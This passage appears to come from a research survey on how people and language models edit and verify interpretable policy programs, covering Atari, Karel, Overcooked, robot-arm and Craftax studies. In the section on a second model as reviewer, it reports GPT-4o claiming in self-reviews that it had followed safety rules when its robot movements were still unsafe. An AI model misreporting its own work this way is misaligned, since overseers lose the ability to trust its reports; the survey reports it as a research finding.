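Few researchers have asked people to edit a policy program and then measured how well the edited program plays. More often, researchers edit their own program and report that the edit worked. This shows that the program can be corrected, but not that an outsider would have found the correction, because the researchers already know the game, the code and usually the fault.

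### Edits by the people who built the tool

Kohler and colleagues made three such edits to programs from INTERPRETER, their distillation method. INTERPRETER first drops inputs that never change, which cuts Seaquest's inputs from 172 numbers to 54. It then runs ten rounds of distillation, each with 10,000 steps of play, keeps the tree that plays best, and merges redundant branches in the printed code. The process takes a few minutes. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the network on six of eight Atari games.

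In Seaquest, the player's submarine shoots enemies and picks up divers. The manual says to rescue as many divers as possible, but the reward comes from killing enemies, so neither the network nor the distilled program brought its divers to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one rule at the top of the program:

```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

The share of episodes in which the submarine saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

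The edit could have raised or lowered the game score, which is separate from the number of rescues. In the printed program, 11 of the 13 original return statements fire a torpedo as well as steer, but the new line only steers. While it applies, the submarine rises without shooting, and shooting earns the reward. But surfacing refills the submarine's air, which may keep it alive longer. The measure of success is also easy to satisfy, since an episode with one rescued diver counts as much as an episode with six. Anyone who wanted to use this edit would need to count all the rescues and check the score.

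Kohler and colleagues knew about the fault from earlier research. An outsider would get little help from the code in finding it, because the problem is a missing rule and no existing line is wrong. Two of the tests use a diver's height, so a reader might assume that the program already deals with rescues. The outsider would have a better chance of noticing the problem by watching the game with the manual at hand. Writing the correction is then fairly easy for someone who knows the names of the objects, though `diver_0` could mean a diver in the water or one on board.

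Kohler and colleagues also edited a Pong program to fix a fault that doesn't show in ordinary play. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions are 99.9% correlated, so a program can use one in place of the other without losing points. In a variant of the game called LazyEnemy, the opponent stands still after returning the ball, and many policies play worse. Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` in the one test that used it. The program then did as well as before in ordinary Pong and no longer got worse in the variant. Earlier researchers had instead hidden the opponent and retrained the network.

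The threshold in that test stayed at 0.25, which probably worked because the interface rescales positions to comparable ranges. If the two heights had been on different scales, changing only the name would also have changed when the test succeeds.

In Tennis, no single program with 16 to 64 nodes matched the network. The players change ends, and good play differs between the near and far sides of the net. Kohler and colleagues distilled one 32-node program for each side and joined them with a test of whether the player is below the opponent on the screen. The combination did better than a single program with 32 or 64 nodes. People decided to split the task and supplied the test that joins the two programs, but the fitting procedure generated the rest.

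All three edits are short, and the code shows exactly what changed. But Kohler and colleagues chose the faults and made the corrections themselves. The 19 practitioners who judged the team's Pong program also rated, in a questionnaire, how easily they could correct it, but they were not asked to try and were told they did not need to read the policies carefully.

### Three newcomers to Karel

In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had outsiders edit programs produced by their method, LEAPS. LEAPS trains a network to place programs with similar behavior close together in an abstract space, then searches that space for a program with a high reward. The programs control Karel, the grid robot from the video-matching study. The researchers chose three tasks that LEAPS had not fully solved and, for each, used the program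 with the median reward from five runs.

Three people edited the programs. They had programming experience but didn't know the language or the tasks. Each had 30 minutes per program, including the time to learn the language, understand the code and test changes. The screen showed animated replays of the current program, along with its reward, the original reward and the best reward so far. Participants could ask for clarification but not for advice on improving a program.

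People first edited up to five statements, then started again with a limit of three. Adding, removing or changing one action, loop or condition counted as one edit. The table gives average rewards, where 1 is the maximum.

| Program | Before | Up to 3 edits | Up to 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FourCorners | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Trivedi and colleagues summarize this as an average improvement of 97% with three edits and 125% with five. Those percentages depend heavily on FourCorners, which started so low that its gain with five edits was 268%. TopOff's gain was only 16%, although all three people made the program perfect. The average reward across the three programs rose from 0.53 to 0.85 with three edits and to 0.94 with five.

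The FourCorners program consisted mostly of a long string of right turns, followed by one marker and two more turns. It marked one corner of four. One participant fixed it by adding two loops and a move near the end:

```
repeat 4 times:
    repeat 9 times:
        move
    put_marker
    turn_right
turn_right
```

The reward rose from 0.25 to 1. The participant didn't clean up the string of pointless turns above this passage, and couldn't have within the limit of three edits. The code was ugly but easy to correct, because a replay immediately shows that three markers are missing, and the cause can be fixed in one place.

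This correction works only on a grid of the right size. On the 100-by-100 grids that Trivedi and colleagues used in other tests, nine steps would leave the robot far from the next corner. The participant could have written "while the front is clear" instead of "repeat 9 times". That would have taken the same number of edits and also worked on larger grids. But the reward shown on the screen came from the small grid, where the two versions do equally well.

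If the reward comes in quarters, one for each corner, the only set of three scores that fits the FourCorners result with three edits (a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.35) is 1, 1 and 0.25. Two people therefore solved the task and the third made no progress, even though all three had already worked on the same program with five edits. With five edits, the scores must have been 1, 1 and 0.75.

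All three people improved all three programs when allowed five edits. This is good evidence that people can correct such programs within half an hour of first seeing them, but three people are too few to estimate how many others could. Even with all three succeeding, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar people who would succeed runs from 29% to 100%. There was also no comparison group, and some of the gains may have come from trial and error instead of an understanding of the code, because the language was tiny and participants saw a new score after every attempt. The researchers also left out CleanHouse, the task on which LEAPS did worst, with an average reward of 0.18.

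### How much people leave unimproved

*Can You Improve My Code?*, by Abdollahi, Ameen and colleagues, reports a larger experiment in which 27 participants, mostly undergraduates, wrote controllers and revised them while watching them play. Twelve worked on LunarLander and 15 on Highway, a game about driving fast on a three-lane road without crashing. Most had more than a year of programming experience. They had 60 minutes, including up to ten to play the game, and started with a short example program in a simplified form of Python. They could run their code, pause it and inspect the numbers it received. They earned 15 to 25 Canadian dollars each, depending on the score of their final program.

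The participants edited their own code, which should be easier than correcting someone else's. The researchers then ran a search procedure called POLIS on the resulting programs to see how much it could improve them.

POLIS changes one line of the program at a time. It tries replacements for the line, starting with the shortest, and tunes any numbers in them. To save time, it first checks how often each new version agrees with a trained neural network in 400 situations where the choice of action matters most. It then tests only the 20 versions that agree most often in the actual game, and keeps the one with the highest score. It moves on to the next line, and stops when a pass through the whole program brings no improvement.

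The table shows the typical score of the participants' best programs before and after this search, calculated from the published individual results.

| Game | People | Median before | Range before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 12 | −115 | −450 to 53 | 67 | −124 to 253 |
| Highway | 15 | 12.7 | 5.1 to 35.7 | 35.4 | 33.4 to 40.2 |

In LunarLander, only one participant's program averaged above zero, while GPT-4o's 59-line program averaged 143.6. In Highway, 11 of the 15 programs crashed in at least 22 of 25 episodes, but after the search, no program averaged more than five crashes.

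The search therefore found large improvements that the participants had missed, and better programs may exist, since POLIS can't find corrections that require changes to several lines at once. But the comparison isn't fair to the participants, because POLIS had a trained network to guide it and far more time. Abdollahi (2022) reports in *Program Optimization with Local Search*, a thesis on the same experiment, that improving one program took between 17 minutes and 14 hours.

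Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that the Highway participants had found the right structure and got only the details wrong. That fits the results, but the search probably arrived at the same simple driving behavior from almost any set of if-statements, so the final scores are weak evidence of the quality of the participants' structures. All 15 improved programs scored about the same, however good or bad the original was, and for nine of them the worst of ten search runs ended at exactly 34.64. In LunarLander, the final scores varied much more, and better original programs tended to lead to better results.

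One participant's Highway program shows how an error can survive repeated testing. Its first condition was:

```
if o[5] == o[1] and o[5] - o[1] > 200: action = 4
```

Here `o[1]` is the sideways position of the player's car, `o[5]` is that of the nearest other car, and action 4 slows down. The full condition repeats the test for a second car. If the two positions are equal, their difference is zero, so it can't exceed 200 and the car never brakes. The participant probably wanted to compare the distance along the road, which is a different entry in the list. Names such as `other_lane` and `my_lane` would have made the contradiction much easier to see.

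POLIS raised this program's score from 6.8 to 39, but it did not restore the rule the participant seems to have intended. The new version brakes only while changing lanes, changes lanes when another car is in the way, and never accelerates. It also contains the condition `o[1] < 7.9317`, which serves the same purpose as `o[1] < 8` in the example program. Abdollahi and colleagues expect participants to understand the improved programs because most of the original structure remains, but they did not test this.

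The participants also had trouble recognizing their own best programs. By Abdollahi's count, 13 of the 27 submitted a program that was worse than one they had already tried, although their pay depended on the final score. One had a LunarLander program that averaged −33 but submitted one that averaged −474. Another had the group's best Highway program, which averaged 35.7, but submitted one that averaged 12.4. These averages come from 100 episodes of LunarLander or 25 of Highway, while the participants saw scores from a few runs at most, so a lucky run could easily have made the worse program look better.

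### Changing a teammate's decision tree

Some policies control an agent that works with a person, who may want to correct it between rounds. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, using Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. They divided 50 people into five groups of ten, and each person played four rounds in each of two kitchens.

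In one group, participants could edit their teammate's decision tree after each round. The tree chose actions based on information such as what each cook was holding and whether a pot was full, and each action was a complete task such as fetching an onion. Participants edited a diagram instead of source code, and could add or remove tests, replace actions, and change the probability of each action, with no time limit. Two other groups had the same trees, unchanged between rounds, and only one of these groups could see the diagram. In the fourth group, a learning algorithm adjusted the tree between rounds, and the fifth group had a neural network as its teammate.

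In the first kitchen, a barrier separates the cooks, so they must pass items to each other. Editing brought no significant improvement there. The editing group's scores fell after the first round and later recovered, which suggests that some early edits made the teammate worse. The group with the neural network did significantly better than every other group, although several people who edited their trees beat that group's best score in the last two rounds.

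In the second kitchen, the cooks can work separately or share ingredients to make more valuable soups. The people who edited their trees reached higher scores there than those whose trees stayed the same, and they improved significantly over the four rounds. Their best scores were not significantly different from those of the group with the neural network, even though the network was much stronger to begin with. In simulated games before the experiment, the network had averaged 295 points and the tree 171.

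Seeing the tree without being able to change it made no measurable difference in either kitchen. This suggests that the gains in the second kitchen came from changing the teammate's behavior and not just from understanding it better, though with only ten people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit from seeing the tree alone.

The participants had very little existing behavior to correct. After simplification, the starting trees had only two leaves (one test) in the first kitchen and three leaves (two tests) in the second. Participants could expand them to 16 leaves, so much of their work was closer to writing a new policy than repairing an old one. A 150-line program would give them more useful behavior to start with, but they could also break it in many more ways.

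People also varied in their ability to edit a tree. In the second kitchen, participants familiar with decision trees improved more. Participants rated the editing tool 58 on average on a usability scale, but some gave it more than 75 and others less than 35. Paleja and colleagues conclude that only a subset of users will benefit unless interfaces improve. No group came close to the score of 408 that two simulated cooks reached by following a simple handwritten strategy for sharing ingredients.

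### Taking over code written with AI help

A developer who edits a policy program often works with code that a language model wrote for someone else. The closest large experiment used ordinary software. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg and colleagues studied 151 people, most of them professional developers. Some participants first added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others were then randomly assigned this code and extended it without AI help. The original developer's use of AI made no significant difference to how long the next developer took or to the quality of the result.

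This is mildly reassuring about code written with AI help, at least when a developer supervised the work, but it is weaker evidence about policy programs that coding agents produce in long, unattended runs. A feature in a web application also tends to have clear requirements, and a developer can often check it by using it once. By contrast, changing when a robot turns may affect everything it does afterwards, and a developer may need several runs to notice the difference.

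### What the successful edits needed

In most of the edits that worked, the fault was visible, a named variable stood for the thing involved, and a person could correct the cause in one place. This pattern helps explain the failures, but it comes from a handful of cases, some of which researchers selected because the edit worked, so it can't be used to predict how often editing will succeed.

A fault is easiest to see when the person knows what the agent should do. Anyone watching FourCorners can count the missing markers, but only someone who knows the goal of Seaquest will notice that the submarine ignores the divers. In Pong, watching ordinary games would not have revealed the fault, because the wrong variable gave almost the same result as the right one. A reader could find the mistake in the code, or a tester could expose it by making the opponent stand still.

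A correction can use a named variable only if that variable already exists. `Ball.y` was already available in Pong, so the edit took one word. The necessary information was also available in the faulty Highway program, but only as an entry in a numbered list.

A program can be hard to correct when several parts have to change together, even if the fault is visible and the names in the code are clear. For example, the expert who tuned the soccer robot's thresholds by hand made almost no progress. LunarLander has the same problem, because braking earlier changes the speed and position at which every later rule takes over. People can often see that the craft comes down too fast without knowing which numbers to change.

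Adding a rule at the top, as in Seaquest, avoids part of this problem because the new rule overrides everything below it. Skipping the rest of an INTERPRETER program for a step is also safe, since the program has no memory. But if the Breakout controller counted its steps further down in the code, a new rule that returned early would also stop the count, and the controller would take longer to detect that the ball was stuck in a loop.

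## Correcting a program by telling a language model what to change

To correct a program by hand, a person has to find the faulty line and work out what to write instead. In an instructed edit, a language model does both. The person watches the agent, describes the fault in ordinary words, and watches again after the model rewrites the code.

Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-HSI*, demonstrate this kind of correction with a group of simulated robots that an operator steers by hand gestures. The operator shows the system a gesture and explains what the robots should do in response. A language model writes the code, and the robots run it without the model. During one run, the operator asked for two new gestures, one to deform the formation vertically and one horizontally. The model added them in 62 seconds, but both gestures did the same thing. The operator told the model they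 should be different, and it fixed this in 25 seconds by changing one line.

We can't infer from this one successful case how often such corrections work or how long they usually take. The operator didn't need to see the faulty line, and the system's instructions forbid the model to ask users for feedback on the code. But the model had just introduced the fault, and the operator noticed it by trying both gestures.

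The steps of an instructed edit require different skills. To notice a fault, people have to know what the agent should do and watch it long enough to see it go wrong. They then have to describe what should happen instead, including anything the model can't guess. Checking the new version is harder than noticing the original fault, because the edit may have broken something else and they don't know where to look. People who read code can sometimes find a fault before it causes trouble, which they couldn't do by only watching the agent.

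### Corrections from watching alone

In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024), non-experts taught simulated robots through a chat window. A language model answered each message with about 10 to 15 lines of code that set goals for a motion planner, and users judged the result by watching the robot. Successful sessions took two to three messages on average, and failed ones took five to six. The median round lasted 56 seconds, most of which users spent watching. Users also decided whether the robot had succeeded, so a session could count as a success despite a fault they had missed.

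In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether corrections for one task also help with the next. Six people supervised a robot arm that had to stand a cup on a table and then a box of pasta on a shelf. After each attempt, a vision model checked whether the robot had achieved its subgoals. If it hadn't, the participant who had watched it fail said what to change. The system stored each correction as a short text with rules and sample code, and the language model read these texts before writing later programs.

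Participants gave an average of 4.67 corrections per trial when the system had nothing stored, but only 0.83 when it had their corrections from the previous task. Three of the six gave none when the system had those stored corrections. In another condition, the robot attempted the pasta task without any new corrections. It succeeded for four of the six participants with the stored corrections and for none without them. The sample is small, but participants could correct the robot by describing movements, such as gripping the cup further to the left, without having to read any code.

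The procedure could also leave faults uncorrected. Participants could not correct a failure that the vision model misclassified as a success, because the model controlled when they were asked for help. The software that selected where to grip was unreliable, and a program with a poor grip sometimes succeeded by luck, leaving no correction to store. The robot failed on the second task for two of the three people who gave only one correction on the first, and succeeded for all three who gave more.

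In a separate test, either an expert or a vision-language model supplied the corrections. Averaged over eight tasks, the final programs succeeded in 81% of attempts after the expert's corrections and 38% after the model's. Chen and colleagues say that a person can easily see when the gripper lets go too far above a surface, but that this is hard to detect from camera images. It therefore seems worth having a person watch the robot, even if nobody reads the code.

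### Code on the screen and a button to fix it

In *RoboCritics*, a study by Kim, White and colleagues (2026), eighteen people programmed a robot arm by chatting with GPT-4o, and could read its programs in the chat. They had ten minutes for each of three tasks: recycling, sorting and preparing breakfast. Half of them also had five expert-designed checks, which examined the arm's simulated movements for collisions, excessive speed, fast thrusts with its fingers first, places where a hand could get trapped, and use of too much space. When a check found a problem, the participant could press a button to send an explanation of it to the model, which then revised the program.

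The researchers scored the finished programs with the same five checks. Each check gave 2 points for no problem, 1 for a warning and 0 for an error.

| Task | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Sorting | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Preparing breakfast | 3.9 | 5.6 |

The differences in the first two tasks were statistically significant. But one group had access to the checks that determined the score, so its advantage is unsurprising. The score also doesn't measure whether the robot did its job, and an arm that never moved would probably score 10. One participant complained that an automatic fix left the robot stuck trying to avoid an object when the robot should have moved over it.

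Many faults remained even with the checks. The programs lost more than 3 points on average, and each check deducts at most 2, so a typical program still had at least two kinds of problem. Participants could choose which checks to run, and mostly chose collisions, speed and space. One wasn't concerned about joint speed because they assumed the robot would work behind a barrier.

Participants could see the code on the screen, but not all of them read it. One said of the automatic fixes, "I didn't really analyze it or take it in", and described pressing the buttons again if the code still didn't work. Another looked at the fixes and learned that changing a number could change how the arm moved. Kim and colleagues don't report how many attempts participants needed.

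### A second model as the reader

If people won't read the code, a model might be able to review it for them. Before their user study, Kim and colleagues put the rules behind the five checks into the prompt and told GPT-4o to review its own programs. It usually approved a program after two or three attempts, and its programs averaged 6.3 points. When the checks examined the simulated movements instead, the model used all five permitted attempts and its programs averaged 7.7. In its self-reviews, it often wrote that it had followed a rule, for example by reducing the speed, when the movement was still unsafe. The test covered only three tasks, so the averages are rough.

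*SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026) had more success with a separate reviewer. Its programs are lists of commands for a simulated care robot, such as moving to an object or grasping it. Before the robot runs a program, a second language model compares it with the user's request and can send it back for revision up to five times. The system also turns command sequences that recur in accepted programs into new commands. Twelve people with little or no programming or robotics experience used both the full system and a version without the reviewer or the new commands.

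| Task | Successes, plain | Successes, full | Prompts, plain | Prompts, full | Minutes, plain | Minutes, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging objects | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 6:09 | 3:20 |
| Preparing a meal | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 6:10 | 3:59 |
| Feeding a person | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 3:48 | 4:16 |

The full system needed far fewer prompts, and 11 of the 12 participants preferred it. In the feeding task, it needed fewer prompts but took slightly longer, probably because that task often required small corrections near the end. For a request such as "a little closer", a quick response is more useful than a careful review. The difference of one success in that task is too small to be meaningful.

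In tests without participants, adding the reviewer raised the success rate on multi-step feeding requests from 2% to 98%. For requests about spatial relations, such as moving a banana to the left of a can, the success rate rose from 24% to 76% with the reviewer alone, but only to 40% in the full system.

The reviewer probably did better than GPT-4o's self-review because it was looking for a different kind of fault. If someone asks the robot to feed them a peach and then a banana, and the program ends after the peach, the mistake is visible in the list of commands. The speed of an arm's joints depends on its geometry and on the software that plans its path, so neither a language model nor a human can work it out from the program alone.

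Participants saw a summary of the commands and an explanation in English instead of the program. Woods and Seifi don't report whether participants read either one, or which faults they missed.

### A readable plan instead of code

*A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning*, by Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani (2025), provides better evidence of reading. Software turned a video of someone wiping a tray into a behavior tree, a structured plan for the robot. The plan covered only the top part of the tray, and some steps put the sponge above the surface instead of on it. Ten people had to extend the cleaning to the whole tray by speaking to GPT-4o. They saw a diagram of the plan that gave each position a plain label, such as a corner of the tray followed by "touching". They could check every new version before the robot moved.

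All ten participants ended up with a working plan, after an average of 2.4 requests. The four with no experience of robot programming averaged 2.5, and the others 2.3. Four of the ten referred to steps by number, so they had clearly read the plan. One of the novices found a fault by reading, without needing to watch the robot fail, and began by telling the model that from step 3 to step 5, "you should be touching instead of above".

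Participants were satisfied with 17 of the 24 changes, partly satisfied with four and dissatisfied with three. Some changes left out part of the request, and others included things nobody had asked for. After the three unsatisfactory changes, participants restored the previous plan and tried again. In one of the partly satisfactory cases, the model did what the participant asked, but the participant had forgotten to mention two necessary positions.

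Merlo and colleagues also gave the model 20 prepared requests to pour more or less water into a glass, and it handled 17 correctly. One failure was "Could you leave a little less space in the glass?", which calls for more water. The model reduced the jug's tilt in the plan, so the robot would have poured less. Someone who looked at the new angles could have caught this before the robot moved. But these plans are simple sequences without conditions, and the researchers expect that more complex ones will be harder for non-experts to understand.

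Zhu (2026), in *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans*, used a summary in English. Thirty-four people, most with little or no experience developing AI, taught a simulated race car by driving it. Half could also give instructions, such as to slow down before corners. A language model turned the instructions into a small program with named quantities, and a fitting procedure set many of its numbers from the recorded driving. The others trained a neural network from their driving alone. Both groups' cars reached about the same speed on the training track, but the group that could give instructions used 44% less driving data, and its cars were faster on new tracks.

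One participant, who never saw the code, learned a variable name from the summary, which said that the program slowed down for a sharp corner ("border=1"). The participant used the name to make a precise request for maximum speed if the road ahead was straight or had "border <0.4", and the new code contained exactly that comparison.

The summary described the program's structure and some of its constants, but not the fitted weights. In a pilot test, the model included a term meant to counteract the car's turning and keep it steady. But in the recorded driving, people steered into bends while the car was already turning the same way, so the fitting procedure gave the term's weight the wrong sign and the car wobbled more. A summary of the structure could have looked sensible despite this error.

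Watching the cars drive also had its limits. The participants who gave instructions had watched their cars on only one track, and they did not expect significantly better driving on unfamiliar tracks than the other group did, although their cars did perform better there.

### Does the code still need to be readable?

Readability may matter less when a language model reads and edits the program. People in several of these studies corrected robots without looking at code, and novices did about as well as people with programming experience when they changed the tray-cleaning plan. In the earlier experiments with hand edits, people who could see the code often left large faults in place. A model can usually find the relevant line faster than a newcomer. Nazzari and colleagues tested prepared requests to modify existing robot behaviors, and all 36 trials produced the intended result, though they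 covered only two kinds of change.

The opposite view is that readability matters more than before, because the person responsible for the program has to check a change they didn't write. One of the stored corrections from Chen and colleagues is an example. The instruction was to keep lowering the pasta box until it touched the shelf, and not to let go if it was high enough to fall. The model's sample code lowers the gripper by up to 25 centimeters, stopping early if it meets resistance, and then opens it without checking that the box has touched the shelf. If the shelf is 30 centimeters below, the robot will drop the box from 5 centimeters up, unless the lowering function itself reports an error. Someone watching test runs could miss this because 25 centimeters is usually enough, but a careful reader could find the problem in a few lines of code.

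This is a good argument for having somebody read the code, but it doesn't show that the robot's user will read it. The participant who kept pressing the fix button had the code on the screen and ignored it. Reading the code also wouldn't have revealed most of the speed problems in that study.

None of these studies settles the question. To settle it, researchers would have to make some faulty edits, show the changed code to only half of the participants, and count how many faults each group caught. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In that study, 35 people planned kitchen tasks for a two-armed robot using three versions of an interface. One showed the full plan and let people edit it, another showed only the plan's main steps, and the third showed no plan. Participants felt more in control with the full version than with no plan, and found the robot's behavior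 more transparent. But these are impressions, which may not reflect how much the interface helped. People in the highway experiment preferred the prose description even though it helped them less.

The evidence so far suggests that people without programming experience will read a short plan in the language of the task, but not necessarily the code underneath. The plan therefore has to be accurate as well as readable. The labels in the tray-cleaning plan are fairly reliable, because software converts any label the model changes directly into a position for the robot. A summary that a language model writes separately can be wrong, like the poker program's docstring, which describes a bravery parameter that doesn't exist, so someone still has to be able to read the code.

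How much a user has to read to check a correction depends on how the model edits the program. The gesture correction changed one line, which a programmer could check quickly. In Zhu's system, the model regenerates the program's structure after every new instruction, so even a small request can change parts of the program that the user never mentioned.

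## How to check that an edit did what was meant

Someone who reads a changed line of code can work out which action the program will now take wherever that line applies. The later effects are harder to work out, because the new action leads to a new state, where the program has to act again. In a game without randomness, each state follows from the previous one:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t)),$$

where $f$ stands for the rules of the game and $\pi$ for the policy. Once the old and new programs take different actions, they may never be in the same state again. Lines that nobody edited then have to deal with situations that were rare or impossible before. The new line can do exactly what its writer wanted and still lower the score. This may be one reason why revisions often backfire, as they did in the Atari runs of Ahmed and colleagues.

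### The Craftax program

Gallego's study of the survival game Craftax records such effects in unusual detail. The player has up to 100,000 actions to gather materials, make tools and armor, find food and water, fight, and descend through eight floors below the surface, the last of which has a boss. The game generates a new world for every episode. At each step the program receives 843 numbers, most of which describe the 9 × 11 cells around the player, so it must build its own maps of everything further away.

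The coding agents Codex and Claude Code wrote the program in C, while Gallego set the objectives and introduced new ways of testing edits. Afterwards, 25 saved versions played the same 2,048 new worlds. The best version from the early rounds, when the agents tested edits only on whole episodes, reached the last floor in six worlds (0.29%). The final version reached it in 1,034 (50.49%).

To get there, the player has to pass eight floors in a row, counting the surface, so the probability of success is a product:

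$$P(\text{floor 8}) = \prod_{k=0}^{7} P(\text{floor } k+1 \mid \text{floor } k).$$

The average chance (geometric mean) of getting from one floor to the next rose from about 48% to 92%. The agents spent three rounds improving each floor separately, as the formula suggests. But the player carries health, equipment and remaining time from floor to floor, so an edit that raises the chance of clearing one floor can lower the chances on later floors. Later tests took this into account.

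| What the agents measured when testing edits | Share reaching the last floor by the end of the stage |
|---|---|
| Results of whole episodes | 0.29% |
| Chance of reaching the next floor | 10.45% |
| Chance of reaching the last floor from a saved game | 15.09% |
| The same, for tasks that span several floors, such as fetching food | 30.18% |
| The same, plus the accuracy of the program's internal estimates | 50.49% |

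Each stage started from the previous program and added more work, so the table doesn't show how much the tests contributed. In two controls, each run only once, agents had the same budget as in the main run but no instructions to use the new kind of test. They reached 1.46% where the main run reached 4.74%, and 21.78% where it reached 28.08%.

Another agent had to start with the advanced tests and no program, and none of its episodes reached the last floor. It rejected all 31 of its edits because it had no successes to compare. Measuring the final result therefore works only if the program already succeeds occasionally.

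### Edits that helped on one floor only

Gallego audited 152 candidate edits from two late rounds of development. The agents had kept nine of them. The 152 include outdated drafts and bug fixes, so keeping only nine doesn't mean that 94% of finished edits were useless.

For 15 edits from the first of these rounds, the audit compared each edit's effect on reaching the next floor with its effect on reaching the last. The rank correlation was −0.71, so edits that helped more with the next floor tended to help less with the last one, or to do harm. Only one edit clearly improved both. A developer who judged these edits only by their effect on reaching the next floor would often have kept the wrong ones, though 15 edits to one program, some of them variants of each other, can't establish a general rule.

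The table gives two examples from the audit and two from later work on the same program.

| Edit | Immediate effect | Effect on reaching the last floor |
|---|---|---|
| Three versions of the code for floors 3 and 4 | Reached floor 5 about 8 points more often | No clear gain |
| A change to the early floors | Reached floor 3 1.85 points less often | Up 4.33 points |
| A detour to make armor | Average armor on entering floor 5 rose from 4.30 to 4.54 | Up 0.01 points |
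| A planner for finding water | Time awake without water fell by half | Down 2.34 points |

The planner led the player past guarded water, where enemies attacked. The armor detour sometimes replaced a piece of armor the player already had, and it could use up materials needed for a better pickaxe. In both cases, the code did what its writer intended but caused harm or waste elsewhere in the game.

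Gallego illustrates the problem with two versions of a subroutine, such as one that fetches food. The first succeeds 90% of the time but leaves the player weak, with a 20% chance of reaching the last floor. The second succeeds only 80% of the time but leaves the player well supplied, with a 50% chance. Their values are

$$0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40.$$

Even if the first version always succeeded, it would be worth only 0.20. In this example, a failed trip ends the game. In practice, the player can give up and return alive, so the tests also included the chance of success after an abandoned trip.

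### Comparing the old program with the new one

An action-by-action comparison is a quick way to find unintended changes. The old program plays a fixed set of worlds while the test software records every action. The new program then plays the same worlds with the same random numbers, and the software finds the first action that differs. Suppose someone has edited a rule for floor 7. If the first difference in even one world occurs on floor 3, the edit had an unintended effect.

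Gallego's agents later improved the program's play in the boss fight with edits that could act only on the last floor, so the edits could not have made play on earlier floors worse. The old and new programs reached the last floor in the same 1,034 worlds, and the records of the other 1,014 episodes were identical. Victories rose from 183 to 581.

After the first difference, the two programs are usually in different states, so comparing further actions says little about which program is better. For that, the tests used paired runs, in which both programs start in the same world with the same random seed and the software compares their final results. Each world $w$ gets a difference $d_w$ of +1 if only the new program succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. With $W$ worlds, the average gain and its 95% interval are

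$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{W}},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences.

The last two versions in the main series had different results in 508 of the 2,048 worlds they both played. The newer one gained 301 and lost 207, a net improvement of 4.6 percentage points, with a margin of about ±2.1 points. If each program had played its own set of 2,048 worlds, the margin would have been about 3.1 points, and reducing it to 2.1 would have taken roughly twice as many worlds. With only 20 paired worlds, the margin would be about 22 points. A person who watches a few games before and after an edit may notice an obvious fault, but can't tell whether the program has become 5 points better.

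Running whole episodes is an inefficient way to test code that rarely runs, so the agents saved the game whenever the old program reached a new floor or began a new task. Each saved game included the full state of the world, the state of the random number generator and the program's memory. Without that memory, a program like the Breakout controller would lose its count of steps since the last point. The old and edited programs then each continued from the saved game to the end of the episode. According to the instructions for one round, this made arrivals on the last floor about 35 times as frequent as in runs from the beginning. The software could also continue the same saved game several times with different random numbers.

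Saved games come from the old program, so they may not include situations that an edit creates. For example, if an edit to floor 2 causes the player to reach floor 7 with less armor, the saved games from floor 7 won't include that. The agents therefore also tested combined edits from the beginning of new worlds, and saved new games after changing earlier parts of the program.

An edit's measured effect also depends on how often the program uses the new code. Fifteen edits looked beneficial when the program used the new routine once and then went back to the old one. For nine of them, the benefit shrank or turned into harm when the program used the new routine whenever it applied. The best results among many noisy tests are also partly due to luck. Nineteen edits did well in the tests of repeated use and went on to a second test with new data. Twelve still had a positive effect, but only three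 of those effects were unlikely to be due to chance.

Developers can also keep old cases as regression tests and replay them after every edit. *Learning Beyond Gradients* recommends replays with fixed random seeds and stored recordings of good play, because a rule that fixes one failure can easily break something that used to work. If an edit only tidies the code, the tests should check that every action stays the same. If it is meant to improve play, they should check the result instead, because requiring identical actions would rule out any improvement.

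Craftax is so random that one lost case may mean little. The newer program above lost 207 worlds that its predecessor had won, yet it was better overall. A more useful regression test would check that the program survives a minimum share of a group of similar saved games, such as 200 arrivals on floor 7 with little food.

All these checks are easiest in a simulator that can return to an exact state, because nobody can restore a real room and robot so precisely. But success in a simulator may not carry over to a real robot, as Choi and colleagues found with their button-pressing program.

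### A fixed machine and 149 rules

Gallego had coding agents separate the Craftax program's general abilities, such as finding a path, from its strategy for reaching the last floor. They started from a later version that had the improved boss fight and that they had translated from C to C++ for speed. The general part, called the machine, keeps the maps, estimates hidden quantities and carries out skills such as travel and crafting. The strategy became a separate program of 149 ordered rules and 152 helper definitions in seven files.

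At each step, the program goes through the rules from the top, and the first rule that produces an action determines what the player does. Rules for survival and combat come before rules for making progress. The machine can also get settings from the strategy, such as how much food to keep in reserve.

The agents moved the strategy in stages and repeated the action-by-action comparison as they went. The final version chose the same action as the original, and gave the same label to the skill it was using, in all 15,564,565 decisions tested. Those decisions came from 320 worlds, 256 of which the agents couldn't use while they worked.

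Decisions within one world are closely related, so the number of decisions overstates the strength of the test. If the 256 unseen worlds are a random sample, finding no mismatch in them still allows for a mismatch in up to about 1.2% of worlds, at 95% confidence. This is strong evidence that the split preserved ordinary play, but the split could still have changed a rule for a very rare situation.

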